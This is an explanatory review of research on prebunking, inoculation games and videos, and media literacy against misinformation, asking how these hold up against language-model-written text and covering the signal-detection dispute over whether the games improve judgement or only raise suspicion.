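# Do media literacy and prebunking still work against machine-written text?

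## What the interventions are, and what machine-written text might change

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Psychologists and teachers have developed several ways to help people resist it. Debunking corrects a false claim after people have seen it, as a newspaper's fact-check does. Prebunking covers any intervention before people see the claim. Media literacy interventions are tips, lessons and courses that teach people how to judge news and online content in general.

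Researchers built and tested nearly all of these interventions on text written by people. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone has been able to get fluent prose on any subject from a large language model, a program trained on a large body of writing to continue a text or follow a written request. Most readers can't tell the resulting machine-written text, whether or not a person has edited it, from human work. It isn't clear how this affects the older lessons. A lesson that tells people to look for bad spelling probably works less well now. A lesson about scapegoating may still work, since a machine-written post can blame a minority for a housing shortage just as a human-written one can.

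The definition of misinformation above follows a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues. The definition includes misleading material because the most troublesome items are often literally accurate. Their example is a *Chicago Tribune* headline reporting that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that health authorities were investigating. No evidence at the time linked the vaccine to the death, but readers could easily infer a link, and the story became the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of 2021.

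Much of the interest in prebunking comes from the known weaknesses of debunking. Corrections reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them, and the benefit fades as people forget the correction. Fact-checkers also have to check claims one at a time, and their work often doesn't reach the people who saw the falsehood. These weaknesses don't prove that prebunking works better, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, describe the results of studies comparing the two as mixed.

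### Inoculation

The best-studied kind of prebunking is inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed around 1960. He began with beliefs that nobody disputes, which he called cultural truisms, such as the idea that people should brush their teeth after every meal. People hold these beliefs confidently but have never had to defend them. McGuire compared a person with such a belief to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but has no resistance. Just as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it builds defences, meeting a weak argument against a belief, together with its refutation, should help a person cope with a strong argument later.

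An inoculation has two parts. One is threat, meaning the person realises, often after a warning, that their belief is open to attack. The other is pre-emptive refutation, in which the person sees one or more of the coming arguments and learns what is wrong with them.

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested the idea on 168 students at the University of Illinois, using four health truisms. Some messages, each about 600 words long, gave reasons for a belief, and others raised two arguments against it and refuted them. A strong attack on the belief followed. On a 15-point scale, belief averaged 12.44 when students had read nothing and 9.94 when they had read only the attack. Reading supporting reasons first barely helped (10.54). Reading refutations first kept belief at 12.16 when the attack used the arguments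 already refuted. When the attack used new arguments, refutations alone did not help (9.96), but refutations combined with supporting reasons kept belief at about 11.25.

He suspected that timing explained the failure. In this experiment the attack came straight after the defence, whereas two earlier experiments with gaps of two days and a week had found protection against new arguments too. People may need time to look for their own reasons once they realise they need some. He also doubted that the results would carry over to controversial beliefs, messages that people choose to read, or attacks by friends, all of which are found in a social media feed.

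*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis's 1961 study, with 679 students at Dutch universities, and again found that inoculation weakened a later attack. The students received the attack two to seven days after the defence. Belief fell by 1.40 points on the 15-point scale among inoculated students, compared with 2.22 among those who had read nothing beforehand and 2.40 among those who had read supporting reasons. On one of the two topics, the benefits of antibiotics, inoculated students did not do reliably better than untreated ones.

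### From one belief to a whole class of tricks

Applying this to misinformation meant moving from truisms to contested subjects. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) used a real piece of misinformation, a petition purportedly signed by more than 31,000 American scientists who doubt dangerous global warming. The 2,167 online participants estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, both before and after reading.

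A chart that gave the true figure, 97%, raised estimates by almost 20 percentage points. The petition on its own lowered them by 9 points. When participants saw the chart and then the petition, the two effects cancelled out. Warning participants between the two that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest disagreement among scientists preserved about a third of the chart's effect. A longer warning, which pointed out that the petition's signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, preserved about two thirds. McGuire's figures would lead one to expect the more specific refutation to work better.

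Specific refutations are slow to produce, however, and someone has to know which falsehood is coming. The dominant approach now is to expose a manipulation technique instead, a persuasive device that recurs across many claims, such as emotional language or a false choice between two options. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, which deals with misleading ways of arguing, is an early example. In their 2025 statement, van der Linden and colleagues call the older approach issue-based and the newer one technique-based. Most of the well-known games and videos are technique-based, and their designers hope they will protect people against many false claims at once.

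Fransen and colleagues object that teaching people about manipulation techniques is no longer McGuire's method. His treatment strengthened a particular belief by getting people to think about it. Lessons about techniques instead train people to recognise a message as manipulative, and people can do that and still absorb what the message claims. The objection seems right about the mechanism. A game about fake news therefore needs its own evidence and can't simply rely on sixty years of support for inoculation, though the objection doesn't show that the newer method fails.

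People often use *prebunking* to mean inoculation, but as *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* notes, they also apply it to warnings and labels that don't refute anything. The broad sense, which includes inoculation as one kind of prebunking, is the useful one here.

### Media literacy

Media literacy developed mostly in schools, with different aims. According to an overview from EBSCO, a research database company, media literacy scholars spent the 1960s analysing the ideological messages in media, and by the 1990s had turned to how audiences make sense of them. In 1982 UNESCO's Grünwald Declaration called on education systems to teach a critical understanding of media. The current definition, in *Media Literacy* from NAMLE, the American association of media literacy educators, covers the ability to access, analyse, evaluate, create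 and act using all forms of communication, so spotting falsehoods is a small part of it.

*The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* treats threat as the theoretical difference between inoculation and literacy training. An inoculated person has realised that someone may attack their beliefs, while a pupil in a class on news sources may not have. In practice the two overlap, since many literacy lessons now warn about manipulation and some prebunking videos look a lot like short lessons. Literacy interventions also last anywhere from a couple of minutes to several weeks, so a claim that "media literacy works", or doesn't, means little unless it specifies the kind of intervention.

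### What a language model changes

Language models make text cheaper to produce and make it read better. Early on, people disagreed about how much the lower cost matters. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) describes the sceptics' argument that propagandists' costs were already extremely low and that someone would still have to check what the model wrote.

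DC Weekly, a website run by a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from other sites and swapped in their own site's name. Then they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite the articles, and their instructions about slant sometimes remained visible in the published text. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier earlier period. The range of topics also widened, partly because the model could translate Russian state media into English. In a survey experiment, readers found the rewritten articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. Wack and colleagues concede that something else inside the operation may have changed at the same time, so the model may not account for the whole increase.

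Polish matters because a foreign influence operation used to have to pay people who wrote good English. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared how well articles by foreign propagandists and articles by GPT-3 persuaded American respondents. GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the originals when a fluent English speaker had improved the instructions or picked out the best output. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and today's models write far better.

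Language models also make it easy to vary a message's wording. Campaigns have often posted one message, word for word, from many accounts, because people tend to believe what they have heard repeatedly. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* is about using a model to reword each copy, which keeps the repetition but removes the identical wording that might have revealed it.

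It is less certain how widely campaigns do all this. In a November review, *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, Murero (2026) judges that current systems can automate large parts of an influence operation, but that evidence of extensive use in real operations remains limited. Covert campaigns are hard to observe, which may partly explain why the evidence is limited.

### Three judgements that people run together

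People arguing about machine-written misinformation often mix up three questions: who or what wrote a text, whether it is true, and whether it is meant to manipulate the reader. Answering one does not settle the others.

A reader who could identify machine-written text perfectly would still make mistakes if they took it as a sign of falsehood. Suppose a town council raises its parking charges, and a local news site publishes its reporter's accurate account, reworded by a language model. The same day, a resident writes a post without AI help, saying that the council will soon fine people for parking in their own driveways because it hates families. The reader would distrust the news story, which is true and free of manipulation, rather than the false and manipulative post.

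Researchers have also failed to separate who wrote a text from whether it is true. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, point out that most studies ask people to sort items into real and fake, which counts a machine's paraphrase of a true story as misinformation. Their own participants rated origin and legitimacy on separate sliders. On automatic detection, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) criticises earlier work for assuming either that people wrote all news or that all machine-written news was fake. It instead sorts articles into four groups, by whether a human or a machine wrote them and whether they are real or fake.

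The distinction matters in practice because it can be easy to tell whether a machine wrote a text but hard to tell whether the text is true. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, trained a classifier on writing style. It could detect a single machine-written sentence inside a human article with high accuracy, but it was 71% accurate at judging whether such sentences were true, where guessing would give about 50%. When the researchers made two changes to a genuine article by adding or deleting a "not", its accuracy was 53%. People's style often changes when they lie, but a language model writes true and false sentences in the same way, so its style doesn't reveal which are false.

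A text can also be both true and manipulative. The *Tribune* headline, for example, was accurate but misleading. All three questions apply to DC Weekly. The site had a machine rewrite articles about real events, with instructions to slant them, and published these around a dozen or so invented stories, including one that claimed Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

Most interventions train people to judge veracity (is it true?) or manipulation. Literacy lessons and fact-checking tips mainly target veracity, and technique-based inoculation targets manipulation. The best-known findings about machine text concern authorship, which people judge little better than by guessing. Loth and colleagues can therefore conclude that readers' ability to detect machine text is no defence and still recommend short inoculation sessions in the same paper.

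Authorship still matters. A thousand posts that agree with each other look like public opinion, and a reader who knew that one operation had produced them all would give them far less weight. Murero locates the deception in this hidden common origin. Using a machine to write does not on its own make a message deceptive.

### From a lesson to actual protection

A good result in a laboratory is some way from a protected public. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that people have to learn the lesson, remember it, and then apply it to everyday content without anyone asking them to. With the conditions that come before and after, there are six steps:

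1. The intervention teaches a sign that people can recognise, such as a manipulation technique or a missing source.
2. Their judgement improves. Becoming equally suspicious of everything, true news included, doesn't count.
3. The sign turns up in the misinformation that people really meet, and seldom in accurate content.
4. People still remember the lesson weeks or months later.
5. They use it unprompted, halfway down a feed, with their minds on something else.
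6. Enough people receive it to matter.

A campaign loses people at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that one reaches half of a country's adults, half of those remember it a month later, and one in five of those who remember it thinks to use it. It then helps one adult in twenty, however well it worked in the laboratory.

Machine-written text is most directly relevant to whether real misinformation still contains the signs people are taught to look for. Forgetting, distraction and limited reach would hold these interventions back even if people still wrote every false story. The following sections cover the steps in this order, starting with what the games and videos teach.

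## How prebunking games and videos work

In Bad News, the best-known prebunking game, the player runs a fake news site. DROG, a Dutch organisation that works against disinformation, wrote the game with researchers at the University of Cambridge. A Dutch version came out in November 2017 and an English one followed. The game is free, runs in a web browser and takes about 15 minutes. Its designers hope that people who have used the tricks of fake news themselves will notice when others use them.

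### Playing Bad News

At each step the player sees a short text or picture, such as a tweet or a headline, and picks from a few responses. Two meters show the site's followers and credibility. According to DROG's *Information Sheet* (2018), a guide for teachers, both rise when the player chooses what a real producer of disinformation would choose. Blatant lies, ridiculous claims and good journalistic practice all reduce followers or credibility, and the game ends if credibility falls to zero.

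The game has six levels, and the player earns a badge in each for learning one technique. In the first, impersonation, the player tweets about something that annoys them and then copies an official account. They might pose as the US Geological Survey and warn of a magnitude 9.3 earthquake near London, or as the children's channel Nickelodeon and announce the end of *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Two Twitter users fall for the hoax. The player then opens a news site by choosing a name and a slogan, and learns that a professional look is little evidence that a site is credible.

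For the emotion badge, the player picks climate change or genetically modified organisms, then chooses whether to attack the scientists, post an emotional story or talk about the science. Talking about the science gets a poor response. For the polarisation badge, the player takes a real local story, such as a chemical spill or a heavy-handed arrest, and exaggerates it to divide left and right. The story gets no attention at first, so the player buys 4,000 automated Twitter followers to spread it. The game ends if the player repeatedly refuses to buy them.

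In the conspiracy level, the first theories are all absurd (one is that schools stopped teaching cursive so that people couldn't read the *Communist Manifesto*), and the followers object. The player recovers by dropping hints and asking questions about a less outlandish theory, such as a World Health Organization plot to indoctrinate people through vaccines. A fact-checker then debunks the theory, and the player starts working towards the badge for discrediting opponents. The player loses points for apologising, while a vehement denial or an attack on the fact-checker keeps the followers loyal. In the last level, trolling, the player applies these techniques to a plane crash, for instance by posing as a victim's relative or faking a photograph, until the head of the investigation resigns.

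Much of the teaching is in the feedback, which rewards bad behaviour. The Daily Dot, an online news site, reported that a player who tries to publish real news is praised and then told, "It's often better to blow an existing story way out of proportion." So a good deal of what the player practises is manipulation without lying.

Inoculation theory requires a weakened dose, but it isn't obvious how to weaken a manipulation technique. *Prebunking interventions based on “inoculation” theory can reduce susceptibility to misinformation* reports that the designers used fictional examples, humour and extreme exaggeration so that players would pay attention without being taken in. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes a five-minute refresher in which people who have already played pick three techniques to revise and use them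 in a new scenario.

### Go Viral! and the 90-second videos

In *Towards psychological herd immunity*, Basol, Roozenbeek and colleagues describe and test Go Viral!, a shorter game about COVID-19. They made it with DROG and the UK Cabinet Office and released it in October 2020. It takes five minutes and covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

The player scrolls through a social media feed, writes an alarming post and watches it spread. This earns an invitation to Not Co-Fraid, a group of self-styled truth tellers. Its members don't find the newcomer credible, so the player backs up the next claims with an invented authority such as Dr Hyde T. Paine of the "University of Life". The player then becomes a moderator and chooses the government, a large charity or a man called Bob from New York as the target of a conspiracy theory, and nationwide protests follow.

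The videos ask much less of people. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, worked with Jigsaw, a part of Google, on five animations of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique:

- emotional language meant to provoke outrage or another strong feeling
- incoherence, meaning arguments that can't all be true
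- false dichotomies, which present two options as the only ones
- scapegoating, which blames a person or group for a problem
- ad hominem attacks, which go after the speaker instead of the argument

Each video opens with a warning that somebody may try to mislead the viewer. It then explains what is wrong with a manipulation technique and finishes with a harmless example. The example for incoherence comes from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers kept politics out of the examples because viewers who think a video is attacking their side tend to defend that side and stop learning.

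### One claim, or a trick that many claims share

Suppose a rumour that the new water meters cause headaches is about to spread in a town. Claim-based prebunking means warning residents that the rumour is coming and explaining how the meters work. That protects them against this one rumour.

A technique-based lesson might teach the same residents about scapegoating. They may then notice it when a post blames newcomers for the wait at the doctor's or for a shortage of school places, even though nobody warned them about either claim. But the lesson won't help them with a post that states that the meters cause headaches, without blaming anyone.

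Researchers had practical reasons to focus on persuasive techniques. In politics especially, it can be hard to establish the facts, but people with different views can agree that an argument offers a false choice. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, add that the content of online misinformation changes constantly while the techniques largely stay the same. A lesson about techniques should therefore stay useful for longer and cover stories that nobody has written yet, though McGuire's mixed results with new arguments don't establish this.

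### Active and passive inoculation

Inoculation can also be passive or active. In passive inoculation, people read or watch a prepared refutation, while in active inoculation they come up with the counterarguments themselves. The theory predicts that active inoculation will work better and last longer, because people think harder about what they produce. This prediction is the main theoretical reason for building games.

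The games may not fit the definition, though. A Bad News player chooses among prewritten options, most of which are pieces of misinformation. *Prebunking interventions* calls the game active because players play the deceiver and make their own media content. That is more active than reading a leaflet, but it isn't the same as working out why a message is wrong.

The evidence on whether active or passive inoculation works better is mixed. When Basol and colleagues compared the game Go Viral! with a set of UNESCO infographics about COVID-19 misinformation, both helped people spot it, and the game had somewhat larger effects. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants and found that, contrary to the theory, passive inoculation and inoculation against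 specific content did better on credibility assessment and sharing intention.

I wouldn't read much into either result on its own. Lu and colleagues compared separate studies, which also differed in topic and in the questions asked. They counted videos as active, along with games, because they reasoned that videos are more likely to prompt people to generate responses. But watching a 90-second video seems closer to reading an infographic than to running a fake news site.

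### The first tests of the games

Roozenbeek and van der Linden published the first evaluation of Bad News in 2019. About 15,000 players volunteered for a survey inside the game and rated the reliability of a few tweets before and after playing. They rated the fake tweets less reliable afterwards, with an average effect of *d* = 0.52. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

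The study was a promising start, but it had obvious gaps. The players had chosen to play a game about fake news, so they probably weren't typical. The survey contained only one fake tweet for each technique. Most importantly, there was no control group, so players might have rated the tweets lower the second time even without playing the game.

The same before-and-after method gave similar results in other languages. Across Swedish, German, Greek and Polish versions, with 5,061 players, the effects ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. In Germany the average rating of the fake tweets fell from 2.59 to 2.13 on a seven-point scale. These players already distrusted the tweets before they started, and the game made them a little more sceptical.

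Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, added the missing control group. They recruited 196 people online and randomly assigned them to play either Bad News or *Tetris* for 15 minutes. Participants rated 18 invented tweets before and after playing, three for each technique. One polarising tweet claimed that a new study had found that right-wing people lie more often than left-wing people. Ratings fell by 0.45 points in the Bad News group and by 0.09 in the *Tetris* group, an effect of *d* = 0.60.

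Players' confidence in their judgements also rose, but only among the 71% or so whose ratings had moved in the right direction. The effect was smallest for polarising tweets (0.14), as it had been in 2019. Basol and colleagues suggest this may be because players can choose which political side to attack in that level, so the lesson may never challenge their own loyalties.

The main result covered only fake tweets, so it doesn't show whether players became better judges or just more suspicious. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the trial with 353 students and more true tweets, and found that belief in the true tweets fell almost as much as belief in the fake ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis of earlier game studies also suggests that players became more suspicious rather than better judges.

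In the first Go Viral! study, players rated how manipulative they found three pieces of real COVID-19 misinformation and three genuine news tweets, with the sources blacked out. Of the 14,755 people who finished the game over a month in late 2020, 2,634 answered the survey both before and after playing, and the analysis included 1,771 adults from that group. Their average rating rose from 5.61 to 6.07 out of 7 for misinformation (*d* = 0.52) and only from 2.63 to 2.66 for genuine news. This is a better result than a general rise in suspicion, but the study again had no control group, and players saw the same six posts twice.

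### The first tests of the videos

The video experiments are the most careful of these early evaluations. In six randomised trials with nearly 6,500 American participants, Roozenbeek and colleagues showed people either an inoculation video or a video of similar length about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten social media posts the researchers had written. Each post had a manipulative version and a neutral version on the same subject, and each participant saw one of the two at random. The posts covered different topics from the videos, so people couldn't spot the manipulation just by remembering the video's example.

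Participants rated whether each post used the technique, whether it was trustworthy and whether they would share it. Success was measured by discernment, defined here as the gap between ratings of the neutral and manipulative posts. The table gives each video's effect on that gap as Cohen's *d*.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
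| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The sixth trial retested the emotional language video a year later and found larger effects (0.67, 0.44 and 0.34). The researchers think the scapegoating video did worst partly because the control group could already spot scapegoating fairly well.

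In every row, the effect on recognising the technique is the largest, as one would expect, since recognition is what the video teaches. But recognition is also the outcome that matters least to society, because the harm comes from trusting or sharing a post that uses the technique. The gains on those two outcomes were about half as large or less.

Even the recognition scores may slightly overstate the videos' effect. For four of the five techniques, participants were asked about the technique by name, for instance whether the post contained a false dichotomy. One group had just watched a video explaining the term, while the other had watched one about freezer burn, so some of the difference between their scores probably reflects learning the vocabulary.

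None of this measured whether people can tell truth from falsehood. Roozenbeek and colleagues say their manipulative posts weren't always false. Emotional language is a particularly awkward case because people often use it honestly. The researchers used sentiment analysis, software that scores the emotional tone of text, to check that their manipulative posts differed in tone from the neutral ones. A reader who learned from the video to distrust every upsetting post would wrongly distrust some that are true and important.

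Invented posts are useful because participants can't have seen them before, and researchers can make each one show a single technique clearly. The drawback is that each post is then a textbook example. Wang and colleagues point out that participants in this kind of research typically see posts that closely match the lesson, see them right after it, and answer a direct question about the technique. In their own simulated feed, where participants weren't asked about the technique, the emotional language video made little difference.

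### Carrying the lesson over to unseen posts

The case for teaching people to recognise manipulation techniques depends on their applying the lesson to posts they have never seen. In the video trials, participants recognised a technique in posts on new topics, which supports this within limits. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden tested it further with two before-and-after surveys inside the game Bad News.

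The first study, with 1,216 players, used misinformation that had circulated in the real world, including six posts that each relied on one of the game's techniques. The average reliability rating for misinformation fell from 2.58 to 2.22 out of 7 (*d* = 0.37). Ratings of two genuine news posts also fell, but by less (0.10).

In the second survey, 968 players rated the accuracy of false headlines that didn't explicitly use any of the six techniques. The average rating fell from 2.52 before the game to 2.41 after it, an effect size of only 0.10. Half the players rated one set of four headlines before the game and another set of four after it, and the rest rated the sets in the reverse order. Players who saw the first set after the game rated it lower than those who saw it before, but ratings of the second set did not differ.

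Roozenbeek and colleagues call this partial cross-protection, meaning some resistance to misinformation that the lesson didn't cover. That term seems generous for an effect this small in a study without a control group. The two surveys also differed in their questions and items, so the missing techniques may not explain the whole gap between them. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people who learn to spot a trick get better at spotting it in new places but get little help with a falsehood that doesn't use it.

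The generalisation claim therefore also depends on real misinformation continuing to use the techniques that people learn. These experiments couldn't test that because the researchers chose the posts. A language model can keep producing new stories, and training people to spot techniques should handle that better than refuting claims one by one. But someone can also ask a model for a false story in the flat tone of a news agency, without outrage or a villain. A reader who had just played Bad News would then be in much the same position as the players in the second survey.

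## Sharper judgement or more suspicion

The first tests of Bad News did not establish whether players get better at telling fake tweets from genuine ones or just come to distrust tweets in general. Psychologists have argued about this since 2023, largely by reanalysing existing experiments with signal detection methods.

### Skill and strictness

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they report one of them. A wartime radar operator, for example, had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or static. An operator who reported every flicker would miss nothing but raise many false alarms, and would seem excellent to anyone who counted only the aircraft caught. According to the John Templeton Foundation, which funds research, work on radar signals laid the groundwork for the theory, and scientists have since applied it to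 visual perception and medical diagnosis.

For news, the theory assumes that each story gives a reader some impression of truth, weak or strong. True stories make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap because some true stories sound absurd and some false ones sound reasonable. The reader picks a cut-off and calls everything above it true. The distance between the two groups is the reader's discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), and the strictness of the cut-off is the response bias, written c.

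Both come from two proportions. Let H be the share of true items that a reader calls true, and F the share of false items that the reader calls true. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the reader accepts true and false items equally often, which is no better than guessing. A c of zero means the reader rejects true items as often as they accept false ones. A positive c means the reader leans towards judging items "false", and a negative c means they lean towards "true".

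In a made-up example, a class judges 100 true and 100 false stories, takes a lesson on fake news, and then judges another 200 stories of the same kind.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| True stories called true (H) | 70% | 55% |
| False stories called true (F) | 40% | 26% |
| Falsehoods caught | 60% | 74% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.14 | +0.26 |

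After the lesson, the class catches 74% of the false stories, up from 60%, but it also rejects 45% of the true ones, up from 30%. Its total of correct answers has gone from 130 to 129, so the lesson made the class more likely to call any story false without making it better at telling true stories from false ones. A researcher who had asked only about the false stories would report that the lesson worked.

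This trade-off is worse outside the classroom, because most news is true. If the same class saw 900 true stories and 100 false ones, the lesson would lead it to reject 14 more false stories and 135 more true ones. Some of those true stories could be important. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines does more harm than believing that 5G masts cause the disease.

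Researchers often ask for ratings on a scale, say from 1 to 7, instead of a yes or no. They can then work out H and F with each point on the scale as the cut-off and plot H against F. This gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50%. If the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. In the example the AUC is 71% both before and after the lesson. An AUC calculated directly from the ratings doesn't need the bell-curve assumption, which is why Modirrousta-Galian and Higham preferred it to d′.

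Many studies use a simpler measure, usually called discernment, which is the gap between the average ratings of true and false items. It is better than looking at false items alone, but it still mixes skill with strictness. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), a research plan that Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay registered before starting their analysis, describes the measure as biased.

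For example, the invented class had a gap of 30 percentage points before the lesson (70% minus 40%). A very trusting reader with the same d′ of 0.78, who calls 95% of true stories true, would also accept about 81% of the false ones, a gap of only 14 points. If a lesson only made this reader as strict as the class was at the start, their discernment would roughly double, from 14 points to 30.

### Where readers start

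Whether extra suspicion helps depends on how suspicious people already are. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated true and false news. In 298 of 303 comparisons, people rated the true items as more accurate than the false ones, with a large average effect (*d* = 1.12). They also rated true news as false slightly more than they rated false news as true (*d* = 0.32).

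People told true stories from false ones about equally well whether the stories suited their own political side or the other. But they rated both true and false stories as less accurate when the stories suited the other side.

So a lesson that makes people more doubtful may worsen the error they already make. Pfänder and Altay conclude that helping people accept true news has more to offer than helping them reject false news. This usefully corrects the idea that the public is gullible, which motivates much of the enthusiasm for prebunking.

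This finding depends on the choice of stories, however. Most of these studies took their falsehoods from fact-checking sites such as Snopes. Three papers instead collected headlines automatically from media outlets as they appeared and had people rate them soon after publication. Those studies, with 10,170 American participants, found weaker discernment and a bias towards belief rather than doubt. A freshly published headline is closer to what people see in a feed than a claim that a fact-checker has already ruled false. It would therefore be rash to assume that readers are normally too doubtful.

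### The challenge to the games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham searched for studies of games about fake news and found five papers for which they could get raw ratings of both true and false items. One was about Go Viral! and the other four were about Bad News. Some of the original researchers had left the ratings of true news out of their main analysis, or out of the paper altogether.

The table shows part of the reanalysis. The bias index in the last column differs from c but works in a similar way. It runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean a leaning towards "false". For the invented class above, it would rise from −0.22 to +0.40.

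| Group | People | AUC before and after | Bias before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, survey inside the game | 13,564 | 88% → 91% | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020 experiment | 96 | 73% → 75% | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| Control group for that experiment | 102 | 70% → 71% | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Bad News, 2021 experiment | 58 | 88% → 88% | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| Control group for that experiment | 60 | 87% → 86% | −0.21 → −0.14 |
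| Go Viral!, survey inside the game | 1,771 | 89% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.13 |
| Go Viral!, experiment | 151 | 86% → 89% | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| Control group for that experiment | 235 | 84% → 86% | 0.08 → 0.11 |

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games don't improve discrimination when the true and false items are comparable, and that they make people answer "false" more often to everything. That comparability matters for the large Bad News survey, where the AUC rose by three points. The survey's researchers invented its three false items but based its two true ones on global news events. Players may well have known about those events already, in which case becoming more suspicious would not have made them doubt the true items.

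Players may still have improved slightly. In the full reanalysis, the AUC rose in seven of the eight groups of players and stayed level in the other, with a simple average gain of about two percentage points. The five control groups hardly changed on average. An experiment with 50 or 100 players can easily miss a gain of two points, so several of the statistically nonsignificant results are compatible with a real improvement, though it would have to be small. In the Go Viral! experiment, the players gained three points and the control group gained two.

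The evidence on bias is firmer. Bias moved towards "false" in all eight groups of players, significantly in seven, and much less in the control groups. On these data, the games mostly made people more suspicious and may also have made them slightly better judges.

### Spotting a trick and spotting a falsehood

Other teams then ran new experiments. One, in 2024, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news reports about misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. It didn't test inoculation, but the psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article on the dispute, treats it as independent confirmation that inoculation raises suspicion without improving judgement.

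In the United States and Poland, most of these interventions lowered belief in both false and true claims. The effects in Hong Kong pointed the same way but weren't significant. Among Americans, only the fact-checks widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims, and every effect had disappeared when the researchers asked again a week later. Lower belief in true claims therefore isn't unique to inoculation games, but the experiment doesn't show whether those games also teach a skill.

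Gordon Pennycook and colleagues at Cornell University and MIT tested inoculation in five experiments, which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarised before their publication in 2024. They wrote headlines based on true and false content about current events, so each one was clearly true or false. Inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people notice such manipulation, but it didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones. People got better at that only when the researchers combined inoculation with an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether content is true.

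A likely explanation is that people who learn to spot a trick don't automatically consider whether a claim is true unless something prompts them to. If so, a game or a video on its own may teach them about manipulation without changing their beliefs much.

The largest of the independent tests is hard to compare with the games. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023), Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues studied 6,816 people. They gave participants one of six short texts with something to remember when they met misleading claims about climate, for instance that climate scientists agree almost unanimously or are trustworthy. Participants then read 20 real pieces of climate disinformation from Twitter.

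The disinformation weakened people's belief in climate change and made them slightly worse at separating true climate statements from false ones. The six texts gave almost no protection against either effect. But they neither taught people to recognise a manipulation technique nor refuted the particular claims that followed. The result is therefore evidence against brief, general reminders called inoculation, and weaker evidence about whether a 15-minute game works.

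### The reply

In October 2025, researchers who had developed many of these interventions published a reply, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Its hierarchical model estimates the effect in each experiment and the overall effect together, so that small experiments contribute without any one of them determining the result. Both games and videos improved people's ability to separate reliable from unreliable news, and neither increased response bias.

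This is a serious answer because it uses the method that the critics had asked for on far more data. Stafford notes that the team also registered its plan in advance and released its data and code. His remaining doubt is that all 33 experiments were the research group's own. If they share a weakness, such as false items with clearer warning signs than real ones have, pooling them will produce a precise estimate with the same weakness. He argues that 33 similar experiments shouldn't count for 33 times as much as one contrary result from elsewhere.

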